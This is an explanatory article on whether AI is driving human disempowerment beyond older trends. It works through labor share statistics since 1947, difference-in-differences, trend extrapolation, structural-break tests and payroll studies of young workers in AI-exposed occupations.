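# Separating AI's contribution to human disempowerment from older economic and political trends

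## The claim, the four trends and the question of cause

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as artificial intelligence replaces them in work, government and culture. Six researchers named the idea in a paper they released in January 2025. It differs from an older worry in AI safety, that a powerful system will seize control in one move, and it is harder to check against evidence. Several statistics that might reflect a slow loss of human influence, such as workers' share of national income and public trust in government, were falling well before generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) came into mass use with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Attributing later changes in these statistics to AI requires separating its effect from those of the causes already at work.

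### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Cultures need people to create them and pass them on. This dependence gives people some leverage even where they have no formal say, and it supports the formal controls they do have, such as voting and choosing what to buy. If AI can supply the labor and thinking more cheaply, people lose that leverage and their formal controls have less support.

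Losses in one domain also make the others harder to defend, and no AI system has to plan this for it to happen. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to influence the state and public opinion against such protection, and replacing people gives them more money to do so.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds that the most convincing versions of the argument involve either misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its operators did not intend) or a few people ending up with most of the power, which is a different outcome from everyone losing it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, leaving little room for the way societies tend to organize, argue and resist when they feel they are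 losing control.

### Four indicators

An indicator is a statistic that stands in for human influence, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers have not agreed on which indicators to use. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025), a follow-up by one of the original coauthors, lists how to choose and measure them among the open problems. Four existing statistics, however, have long histories and a plausible link to the argument.

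Labor share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It serves as a proxy for how much the economy needs people's work, and so for their bargaining power. It leaves out capital income, which Davidson points out would still go to human owners if wages disappeared, although few people own much capital. Labor share can also fall while pay rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) derives the labor share that maximizes wages in a competitive economy and estimates that further automation would lower the share while raising average wages.

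Surveys measure trust in institutions by asking people how much confidence they have in government, courts or the press. Trust serves as a proxy for political influence, on the theory that people trust institutions that are accountable to them, but the two are only loosely related. Trust can fall because citizens have learned of a real abuse, and it could stay high under a government that uses AI to deliver good services but gives citizens no say.

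Financialization is the growing role of financial firms, markets and motives in an economy. It serves here as a proxy for control over investment, including who decides which companies get money and which plants close. But finance also grows when an aging population saves for retirement, and households ultimately own much of what investment funds manage.

Platform concentration is the dominance of a few digital firms over markets in which others trade, advertise or communicate. It serves as a proxy for control over what people see and buy. According to an essay on the technology site Techdirt, Amazon chooses which products appear as promoted results, and X demotes posts that link to other sites. A firm's market share shows that it can steer its users, but not how much it does so. Because people run these firms, a rise in concentration may reflect influence passing from many humans to a few,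 rather than to AI.

### The objection from older trends

All four indicators were moving before generative AI. US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox*. A longer series in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) shows a decline of about 19 percent, not percentage points, from its 1960 peak. The paper attributes this decline first to globalization and automation and later to "superstar" firms, the few very large companies that came to dominate their industries. Americans' trust in their federal government dropped steeply between the mid-1960s and the end of the 1970s. Finance took a rising share of US output in the 1980s and 1990s. Google, Amazon and Facebook held dominant positions by the 2010s.

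Suppose labor share falls by another point over the next two years. People who think AI is displacing workers would have expected this, but so would people who think AI has had no effect, because the fall continues the old trend. It is therefore very weak evidence for one view over the other.

One of the hypothesis's original coauthors acknowledges in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that the process may already be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, and finds it "a bit unclear how far back to go". It is also unclear when AI's contribution began. Platforms were ranking posts and products with machine learning long before 2022, so the older trend in platform concentration already involves some AI.

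The objection removes one kind of evidence and leaves the hypothesis standing. The hypothesis is mainly a forecast about AI that can replace people across most work, and today's statistics cannot refute that. AI could also add to a movement that other forces began. The programmer and lawyer Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, builds his case on this possibility: AI need only amplify existing trends, especially the concentration of capital, to damage democracy. On that view the thing to look for is a steeper slope, since the direction was set long ago. (Proponents themselves differ on whether disempowerment would continue old trends or break with them.)

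### Three questions that run together

Arguments about gradual disempowerment often shift between three questions that need different evidence: whether the indicator moved, whether AI caused part of the movement, and whether that part amounts to lost human influence.

Statistical agencies and survey firms can determine whether an indicator moved, despite some disputes over definitions. Whether the movement amounts to lost influence depends on what one counts as influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who use AI to write all of their code may not be disempowered in any important sense, and a count of AI users would not show whether they are. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose that organizations and governments track the human share of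 "decisive coalitions", roughly the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. That seems a better measure than any of the four above, but a count begun in 2026 has no readings from before generative AI. The cruder indicators do have such readings, and without them it is hard to say what AI changed.

An indicator's movement alone does not show whether AI affected it. Labor share could fall a long way for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could hold steady because a tight labor market offset AI's downward effect.

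### Effect, counterfactual and confounder

The causal effect of AI on an indicator is the observed outcome minus the counterfactual, which is the value the indicator would have had without AI:

effect of AI = observed outcome − outcome without AI

Nobody observes what an indicator would have been without AI. Suppose a country's labor share fell from 58% in 2021 to 56% in 2026. AI's effect is the gap between 56% and what the share would have been in 2026 without AI, not the 2-point fall. If the share would have fallen to 56.5% anyway, the effect is −0.5 points, and if it would have recovered to 59%, the effect is −3 points. Researchers' methods differ mainly in whether they estimate the value without AI from the indicator's own past, a less affected occupation or country, or an economic model.

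The easiest way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to extend the old trend line, but Jedlička's criticism of the disempowerment scenarios applies here too, because trends provoke reactions. A labor share that had fallen for forty years might have kept falling without AI, or the decline might have set off a wave of union organizing and tax reform.

A confounder is another cause that coincides with AI and can be mistaken for it. Interest rates are the standard example for recent years. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher borrowing costs hit technology companies hard, and their staff do much of the work that language models handle well. The pandemic hiring boom also ended at about the same time, at many of the same companies.

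Researchers also have to decide whom AI has affected. Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone there uses it. Adoption is actual use by a worker, firm or country. A bookkeeper whose employer forbids chatbots has high exposure but no adoption. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) scores occupations by the share of their tasks that language models could affect. Scores for broad occupational groups range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

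Adoption and exposure each have weaknesses as measures. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters may already have been growing or cutting staff. Exposure depends on the nature of the work, so firms cannot select themselves into it in the same way. But it measures only potential use, and exposed occupations differ from unexposed ones in many ways besides AI. For example, a pandemic or a rise in interest rates affects office workers and builders differently.

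### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to compare such groups is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with the classic case, a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared how fast-food employment changed there and in neighboring Pennsylvania between February and November. They used Pennsylvania's change to estimate what New Jersey's would have been without the increase.

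An invented example for AI, with labor share in percent:

| | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industries | 62 | 57 | −5 |
| Comparison industries | 60 | 58 | −2 |

estimated effect = change in exposed group − change in comparison group = (−5) − (−2) = −3 percentage points

The comparison industries lost 2 points to globalization, superstar firms and other causes. If the exposed industries also lost 2 points to these causes, they would have been at 60% in 2025 without AI. They were actually at 57%, so the method attributes the remaining 3 points to AI. The two groups do not have to start at the same level.

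They do have to be on the same course. This is the parallel trends assumption: both groups would have changed equally without AI. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) states it as

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

Here Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are a unit's outcomes before and after the time of treatment if no treatment occurred, A is the unit's group, and E is an average. The equation means that without treatment, the average change would be the same in each group. No data can confirm this, because Y₁⁰ is counterfactual for the exposed group and cannot be observed.

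A little algebra shows what happens when it fails. The exposed group's change consists of AI's effect plus that group's own trend. The comparison group's change is just its own trend. Subtraction therefore leaves

estimate = effect of AI + (trend of exposed group − trend of comparison group)

The bracketed term is zero if the trends are equal. Any difference between them is added in full to the estimate, where it looks exactly like an effect of AI.

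Suppose the invented industries also have figures for 2017: 67% in the exposed group and 62% in the comparison group. Between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the exposed industries lost 5 points and the others lost 2. If the exposed industries simply kept falling 3 points further every four years, the table would still give −3 even though AI had no effect. Had the earlier divergence been 1 point, an analyst might subtract it and report −2, but this also assumes that the divergence would have continued at the same pace. An event study, which estimates the difference period by period, at least shows an early divergence. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, a review of the method, count possible violations of parallel trends as one of three main lines of recent work on it.

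US unemployment provides a real example close to the invented case. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation. Occupations exposed to AI typically had a risk 20 to 80% lower than less exposed ones, but that advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was launched. A regression that dates the arrival of AI to November 2022 still yields a large and highly significant effect of exposure after that date. When Frank and colleagues let exposed occupations respond differently to the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, the effect was no longer significant, and the terms for the period after the launch added almost nothing to the model's fit. This shows that November 2022 is a poor dividing line, but one national interest rate over a few years, rising just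 as AI spread, is weak evidence that monetary policy caused the whole change.

*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two more assumptions of the method. One is no anticipation, meaning that the treatment has no effect before it arrives. Employers violate this assumption if they stop hiring because they expect better AI next year. Jedlička argues that some of the most consequential disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. Frank and colleagues considered whether anticipation could explain the early rise in risk they found. They thought it unlikely, because risk should then have kept rising as AI spread after the launch, and it did not do so through 2025.

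The other assumption is no spillover, meaning that AI's effect on the exposed group does not change outcomes in the comparison group. This fails if programmers who lose their jobs compete for work in the comparison group and push down pay there. Part of AI's effect is then included in the comparison group's change, and the subtraction removes it. The subtraction also removes any effect AI has on every group at once. If AI had taken 1 point of labor share from all industries in the table, on top of the 3 points specific to the exposed ones, its true effect on the exposed industries would be −4. The estimate would still be −3, and the comparison industries would appear unaffected. This is a serious gap for a hypothesis about whole societies, because the aggregate effect, which AI has on everyone, could be the larger part.

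## What long-run statistics on labor's share of income show

Labor share has an unusually long record among the four indicators. Quarterly data for the United States begin in 1947, so they cover about 75 years in which generative AI played no part. Most of the decline occurred in those years. Whether the decline since then is unusual compared with the earlier pattern depends on the measure of labor share and the starting year.

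### The US series since 1947

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labor's share by dividing the pay and benefits of people working in nonfarm businesses by the value of what those businesses produce. Workers received about 65% of that output in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a peak of 66.2% at the end of 1960. By the first quarter of 2000, the share had slipped only slightly, to 63.9%, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It fell more steeply after that.

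The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first reported a record low of 52.9% for labor's share in the second quarter of 2026, then lowered the figure to 52.8% in the September edition of its quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The November 5 release gives 53.0% for the third quarter and also describes that as the lowest level since 1947.

Both descriptions were correct when the agency made them. On September 30 the Commerce Department revised the national accounts back to 2021, and the BLS recalculated its own figures to match. The agency also publishes the series as an index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* labor share, which now stands at 94.362 for the second quarter and 93.729 for the third. Since 93.729 corresponds to 53.0%,

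second quarter of 2026 = 53.0 × 94.362 / 93.729 = 53.4%

The well-known 52.8% figure is therefore out of date, and comparing it with the new 53.0% shows a small rise where the consistent figures show a fall. Economists call each dated set of figures a vintage, and it is easy to mix vintages of this series by mistake. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1% in May, 53.7% in August and about 54.0% in November. Revisions of that size are as large as many quarterly changes, and the agency is due to revise the third-quarter figure on December 8.

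The table uses the data as published in November. The revision went back only to 2021, so earlier published figures did not change, including the 2019 value, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* index. The 2023 and 2025 values are the release's index of labor cost per unit of output divided by its index of output prices, which gives labor share.

| Quarter | US labor share, nonfarm business (%) |
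|---|---|
| Q4 1960 | 66.2 |
| Q1 2000 | 63.9 |
| Q4 2019 | 56.3 |
| Q1 2023 | 54.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 54.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0 |

Labor's share of income has fallen 13.2 points from its peak. It had already fallen 11.7 points by the first quarter of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. It then stayed roughly level for two years, and fell about 1.5 points more after early 2025.

### Why economists date the decline differently

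Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of income as stable at about 60% for a century. Federal Reserve Governor Barr says the decline began in 2001 in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) places its start in the early 1980s. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly describe different statistics.

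The first difference is the sector each series covers. The BLS leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, and its nonfarm business sector made up about 76% of US output in 2025. The University of Groningen and University of California, Davis' *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, part of the Penn World Table database, covers the whole economy. In that series, US labor share was 62.8% in 1950, 62.4% in 1980 and 59.2% in 2019, and stayed between 58.6% and 64.9% in every year up to 2021. "Stable at about 60%" describes those numbers fairly, but not the BLS series, which fell around 9 points between the early 1950s and 2019. Including government helps steady the broader measure because national accountants value most of what government produces at cost, and much of that cost is wages.

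The Penn figures also show why 2001 is a better starting date than 1980 for the U.S. decline. The share dipped in the early 1980s, recovered to 64.0% in 2001, which was higher than in 1980, and then fell to 58.6% by 2010. A separate annual measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* labor share, follows the same pattern, with 67.8% in 1987 and 67.7% in 2000. If *Resolving the automation paradox* uses this series, nearly all of the fall it reports came after 2000. Journalists still often use the earlier date. *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year* (Angelo, 2026) describes a pattern that has been accelerating for nearly 50 years.

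Karabarbounis and Neiman gathered data on 59 countries, found downward trends in 42 of them, and estimated the global decline at about 5 percentage points. This made a worldwide cause look likely, since no single country's labor law or tax code could explain it. But Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, found that countries define the corporate sector differently. The US corporate sector contains no self-employed people and few dwellings, while many other countries include large numbers of both. After they adjusted for these differences, labor share was fairly stable in the major economies other than the United States and, to some extent, Canada. If they are right, much of the international decline reflects housing, and the US decline needs an explanation more specific to the United States.

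A second difference concerns the income of the self-employed. A plumber who owns her business earns a single income from both her work and her van, and no record shows how much comes from each. The BLS assumes that business owners earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector and counts that amount as labor income. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, concluded that about a third of the published decline in the US labor share up to that time was an artifact of this procedure.

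Another option is to leave the self-employed out of the numerator, as the Commerce Department's figures on employee pay and benefits do. This gives a much lower labor share. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that such pay is on course to make up less than half of US income in 2026, for the first full year since records began in 1929. The 50% line has no economic meaning, and the BLS measure is still 3 points above it.

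### Depreciation, taxes and retained profits

Nearly all these measures divide by gross output, but part of gross output only replaces worn-out equipment, so nobody can spend it. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays workers 56 and sets aside 14 for depreciation. Workers get 56% of gross output and 65% of the 86 that remains after depreciation. If firms then shift from buildings to computers, which wear out faster, depreciation might rise to 17 and pay fall to 54. Workers' share of gross output would drop 2 points, but they would still get 65% of what remains after depreciation.

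Depreciation matters more than usual in an AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports from census data that net US imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Servers wear out quickly, and their depreciation will push the gross labor share down even if they replace no workers. An analyst could mistake that decline for displacement by AI.

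Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs, also take a slice of national income before either workers or owners receive it. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, builds on this point to argue that the alarm is misplaced. Long writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, and compares the growth of several kinds of income between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026:

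| Kind of income | Growth (%) |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68 |
| Rental income, including the rent homeowners in effect pay themselves | 92 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87 |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113 |
| of which retained by companies | 168 |
| Dividends and interest paid out | 52 |

Long concludes that little of what workers lost went to shareholders as cash. Homeowners and the government gained, and companies kept most of the growth in profits to reinvest.

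The argument counters the claim that a falling labor share must mean larger payouts to investors, but it does less to explain the fall. Growth rates do not show how much of the lost share went to each category, because a small category can double and still account for little of the change. The point about rent applies to the Commerce Department's measure but not to the BLS series, which excludes owner-occupied housing and has still fallen to a record low. Retained profits still belong to shareholders, who gain as the company becomes more valuable. These profits also offer little reassurance about disempowerment, since managers can reinvest them in servers that replace people.

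### The explanations offered before generative AI

Economists had a crowded field of explanations by 2022. One of the best known is that capital goods became cheaper, above all computers. Whether this lowers labor share depends on how readily firms swap workers for machines. Economists summarize that in a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the standard model,

capital income / labor income ∝ (cost of capital / wage)^(1 − σ)

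When the cost of capital falls by 10% relative to wages, the effect on labor share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If σ is 1.25, firms buy so many more machines that capital income rises 2.7% relative to labor income. If σ is 0.8, they buy more machines but spend relatively less on them, and capital income falls 2.1% relative to labor income. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at about 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the global decline in labor share to cheaper investment goods. Economists still disagree about σ, and many other estimates are below 1, which would mean that the same price fall raised labor share.

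Automation can lower labor's share whatever the value of σ, because a firm that installs a machine to do a task workers used to do moves that task's income from labor to capital. New kinds of work tend to raise the share. On this account, the share falls when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, so a decline could result from either faster automation or slower creation of new tasks.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin favored trade as the explanation. American firms moved the labor-intensive parts of production abroad, and what remained at home used more capital per worker. GDN Online names both globalization and the weakening of organized labor as causes of the long decline. Unions matter because many firms earn more than they need to stay in business, and bargaining determines who gets the surplus. The national labor share also falls when large firms with low labor shares take business from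 smaller rivals, even if no firm changes how it divides its own income.

Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, reviewed studies of why labor's share of income has declined. They found that the effects estimated in these studies add up to many times the actual decline, so the studies cannot all be right about how much their proposed causes contributed.

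The causes of changes in labor's share are hard to separate, partly because they overlap. Cheaper computers make automation profitable and help big firms manage thousands of branches. Unions bargain from a weaker position when machines could replace their members. Separate studies of computers, big firms and unions therefore count some of the same lost income. Causes can also depend on each other. If a new machine lowers pay only where there is no union, either removing the machine or restoring the union would bring pay back up, so two careful researchers could each attribute the entire loss to a different cause. Grossman and Oberfield also warn against scaling up a comparison between industries into a national total, because such comparisons miss whatever happened to every industry at once.

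Estimates of AI's effect will face the same problems. Suppose the recent fall in labor's share is 1.5 percentage points. One study attributes 1 point of it to AI, and others attribute 1 point each to higher prices, dominant firms and a weak job market. Together the estimates come to 4 points, but no one could detect the excess from the AI study alone. A credible estimate has to come from a model that also includes the rival causes, so that their contributions add up to the actual fall. The model also needs an explicit rule for handling any part of the fall that two causes produced jointly.

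### Extrapolating the old trend

A straight line fitted to labor's share of income in the years before generative AI, then extended forward, shows where the old trend would have led. A naive reader could attribute at most the gap between that line and the actual share to AI.

The annual series from the University of Groningen and University of California, Davis can be used for a worked example. It ends in 2023, at 56.8%, so the 2026 figure has to be estimated. The BLS share averaged about 2.1% lower in the first three quarters of 2026 than in 2023. If the whole economy's share fell in the same proportion, it is now about 55.6%. This estimate is rough because labor's share in government and housing may not have moved with its share in business, but the choice of trend line affects the result more.

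Each line is share = a + b × year, with a and b chosen by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the line and the data. All three lines use data up to 2022.

| Years used | Slope (points a year) | Line's value for 2026 (%) | Gap in 2026 (points) | Gap already present in 2022 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2022 | −0.07 | 58.9 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| 2000–2022 | −0.20 | 57.1 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
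| 2010–2022 | +0.02 | 59.2 | −3.6 | −1.5 |

AI could account for at most 1.5 or 3.6 points of the shortfall in labor's share, depending on the year the trend line starts. A line from 2000 starts near a peak and slopes steeply down, so the present low looks close to normal. A line from 2010 starts after the big drop, when the share was flat, so the present looks alarming. A line from 1980 averages a flat period and a steep one and describes neither well. There is a decent argument for each starting year, and the fit cannot show which trend would have continued.

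The last column also weakens the naive reading, because in two of the three cases more than 40% of the gap already existed in 2022, when ChatGPT was public for only one month. The gaps that opened after 2022 are closer together, at 1.7, 1.2 and 2.1 points. Gaps of that size are weak evidence, given how much the share has moved on its own.

Labor's share has swung this much before. The same series rose 3.1 points between 1997 and 2001 and fell 3.5 points over the next four years, compared with a fall of about 2.0 points from 2022 to 2026. AI could also have reduced the share by more than the gap from any of these lines if the share had been about to recover, as it did in the late 1990s.

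### What a structural-break test adds

A structural-break test asks whether one line fits the whole period or whether two lines, one before a certain date and one after, fit so much better that chance is an unlikely reason. The classic version, the Chow test, compares the squared misses:

F = [(R₁ − R₂) / 2] / [R₂ / (n − 4)]

R₁ is the sum of squared errors from a single fitted line, R₂ is the sum from two separate lines, and n is the number of observations. The 2 is the number of parameters the second line adds (its slope and intercept), and the 4 is the total for both lines.

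The Penn figures for 1980 to 2022 give R₁ = 58.2. Splitting them between 2000 and 2001 gives R₂ = 36.1, and with 43 years of data F comes to about 12. Anything above 3.2 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The first line slopes slightly upward and the second falls by 0.18 points a year, which supports Barr's dating for the United States. (The true evidence is weaker than an F of 12 suggests. The formula treats each year's miss as independent, whereas a low year for labor share tends to follow another low year.)

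The test is more reliable than judging a chart by eye, and it can show that a change in slope is larger than the ordinary noise. It is much less useful for a recent date. When analysts let the data choose the date, they usually exclude dates in the first and last 15% of the observations, because a line fitted to a handful of points can have almost any slope. In the quarterly series from 1947, that rule excludes the last twelve years. Even if the data start in 2000, it excludes about the last four years, which is nearly all the time since ChatGPT's release.

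An analyst can instead pick late 2022 in advance and test that date alone, but such a test will often come out significant when the real change happened somewhat earlier, as Frank and colleagues found with unemployment risk. The same problem arises with labor share, because the largest one-year fall since 1950 in the Penn series, 1.8 points, came in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was available.

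Several events could plausibly explain that fall. Labor's share had jumped to 60.6% in 2020, when output fell faster than pay, and some of the later decline was a return from that level. Prices then rose quickly, and because pay tends to lag prices, inflation can shift income from workers to firms for a year or two. The Federal Reserve's rate increases slowed hiring soon afterwards. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies also shifted to a higher level across the pandemic. A break test would show the combined effect of these events as a single date and could not separate their contributions.

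### Productivity, prices and the latest fall

Analysts disagree about what caused the most recent decline. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global in June, attributes the low share and rising productivity at least partly to the adoption of AI, and Phillips notes that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues in Roytburg's September 2026 article that the productivity gains behind the falling share largely predate the AI boom. Daco attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and companies hiring less after overstaffing in the pandemic. AI's contribution so far, in Daco's view, has been to concentrate the gains further. Daco thinks the share could keep falling, even below 50%.

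The BLS figures allow a partial check, because changes in labor share break down into parts:

change in labor share ≈ change in hourly pay − change in output prices − change in productivity

| Percent change | Hourly pay | Output prices | Productivity | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| Year to Q3 2026 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.1 | −1.6 |

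Labor share fell much more in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when productivity growth was about its average since 1947, than in 2024, when productivity rose 3.2% and pay kept up with it. If AI were lowering labor share mainly by making workers more productive without paying them for it, we would expect the share to fall most when productivity grew fastest. The difference was in prices, which rose at an annual rate of 7.0% in the second quarter of 2026 while hourly pay rose at 4.0%, during what Roytburg describes as a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation.

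This supports Daco on timing and suggests that some of the latest fall could reverse if pay catches up. AI may still have contributed. Workers who fear replacement may settle for smaller raises when prices jump, and the companies that sell AI may be earning large profits with few employees. Either would lower labor share without a surge in national productivity. Productivity growth might also have slowed further without AI, in which case AI made a real contribution even in an average year. The estimates that find AI exposure lowers labor share compare industries, which cannot be done with a single national series.

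## Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

Employment data by occupation, unlike a single national series, let researchers compare workers who are more and less exposed to AI. If AI is displacing workers, employment should weaken more in software and customer service than in plumbing or house cleaning, where language models are of little use. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make this comparison with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and given a major revision in August 2026. They describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused, but much of the argument over the study has been about causation.

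### Payroll records and exposure scores

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018 and covers more of the period before ChatGPT. Government surveys are more representative, but they include too few 23-year-old programmers to track month by month. The ADP sample overrepresents manufacturing and large firms, and about 30% of its workers have no job title on file. Where possible, the researchers fill in missing titles from the same worker's other records.

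Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their main exposure scores from Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors, who in 2023 had GPT-4 rate the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes at equal quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations by score into fifths. Janitors and plumbers are in the least exposed fifth, nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers in the most exposed.

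### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. The headline figure divides one by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as it did in less exposed ones. This is a difference-in-differences in ratio form. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

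Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, in line with other occupations. This is evidence against a slump in demand for software as the cause, because a slump should hurt older programmers as well as young ones. It is not conclusive, since firms that want to shrink often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which affects the young first. The payroll records fit this pattern. After 2022, the rate at which young people left or lost jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed, so the gap came from weaker hiring. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations.

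Total employment among young workers fell 1.9%, so the gap also does not mean that 19% of them lost jobs. The two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, and their decline reduced its total employment by about 6 points. Growth in other occupations replaced about 4 of those points. Some of that growth may have come from people who would otherwise have become programmers or clerks, which is the spillover problem. If employment in less exposed occupations would have stayed flat without these people, the right divisor is 1.00 and the shortfall is 11%.

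The size of the gap may be particular to ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, over 2022 to 2024. The most exposed fifth fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the payroll records but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, where the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.5 to +1.1. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps in the two sources are nearly the same, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs gained in the survey. Census revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference. Even so, applying the 19% figure to the whole country would be a mistake.

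### The regressions and their controls

Dividing two growth rates does not allow for other differences between the occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also run a regression on about 600 occupations, separately for each age group:

employment change = a + b₂Q₂ + b₃Q₃ + b₄Q₄ + b₅Q₅ + controls + error

The outcome is the proportional change in an occupation's employment since November 2022. Q₅ equals 1 for occupations in the most exposed fifth and 0 for the rest, and Q₂ to Q₄ work the same way for the fifths in between. The coefficient b₅ measures how much worse the most exposed fifth did than the least exposed. Re-estimating the equation with each successive month as the end date produces an event study.

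The table gives b₅ for workers aged 22 to 25, using the panel that starts in 2018.

| Controls | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.036 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 |
| Work from home | −0.152 | 0.046 |
| College share | −0.091 | 0.053 |
| All three | −0.080 | 0.057 |

In the first estimate, employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 18 points relative to the least exposed. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from −0.25 to −0.11. Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, and adjusting for remote work changes little. Adjusting for college share, the proportion of an occupation's workers with a degree, cuts the estimate in half. With all three controls, the interval runs from −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both no effect and the original estimate.

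A different event study compares jobs inside the same firm:

log E(y_fqt) = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt

Here y_fqt is the number of workers of a given age at firm f, in exposure fifth q, in month t. The term α_fq accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β_ft accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a budget cut. With both accounted for, γ_qt measures how the number of workers in each exposure fifth has changed since November 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth.

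By June 2026 γ was −6.8 log points (roughly percent) for the most exposed fifth and −11.3 for the next one. The estimated loss was therefore smaller for the most exposed fifth, though the difference could be noise. The estimate for that fifth has also been unstable. It was −11.7 in the August 2025 version, but with the same sample rules, newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, it is −5.3 and no longer statistically significant. The within-firm method may also remove some of AI's effect, because if AI leads a firm to hire fewer people of every kind, β_ft absorbs that decline.

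### Education as a confounder or a channel

The gap shrinks from −0.179 to −0.091, so 0.088 of it is associated with college share. Whether that part can be attributed to AI depends on why occupations with more graduates lost young workers.

Graduates may have had trouble in the job market for reasons other than AI. Pandemic schooling may have left recent classes less prepared, or employers may have hired too many graduates in 2021. If so, exposed occupations would have lost young workers even without AI, because they employ more graduates. College share would then be a confounder, and −0.091 would be the better estimate.

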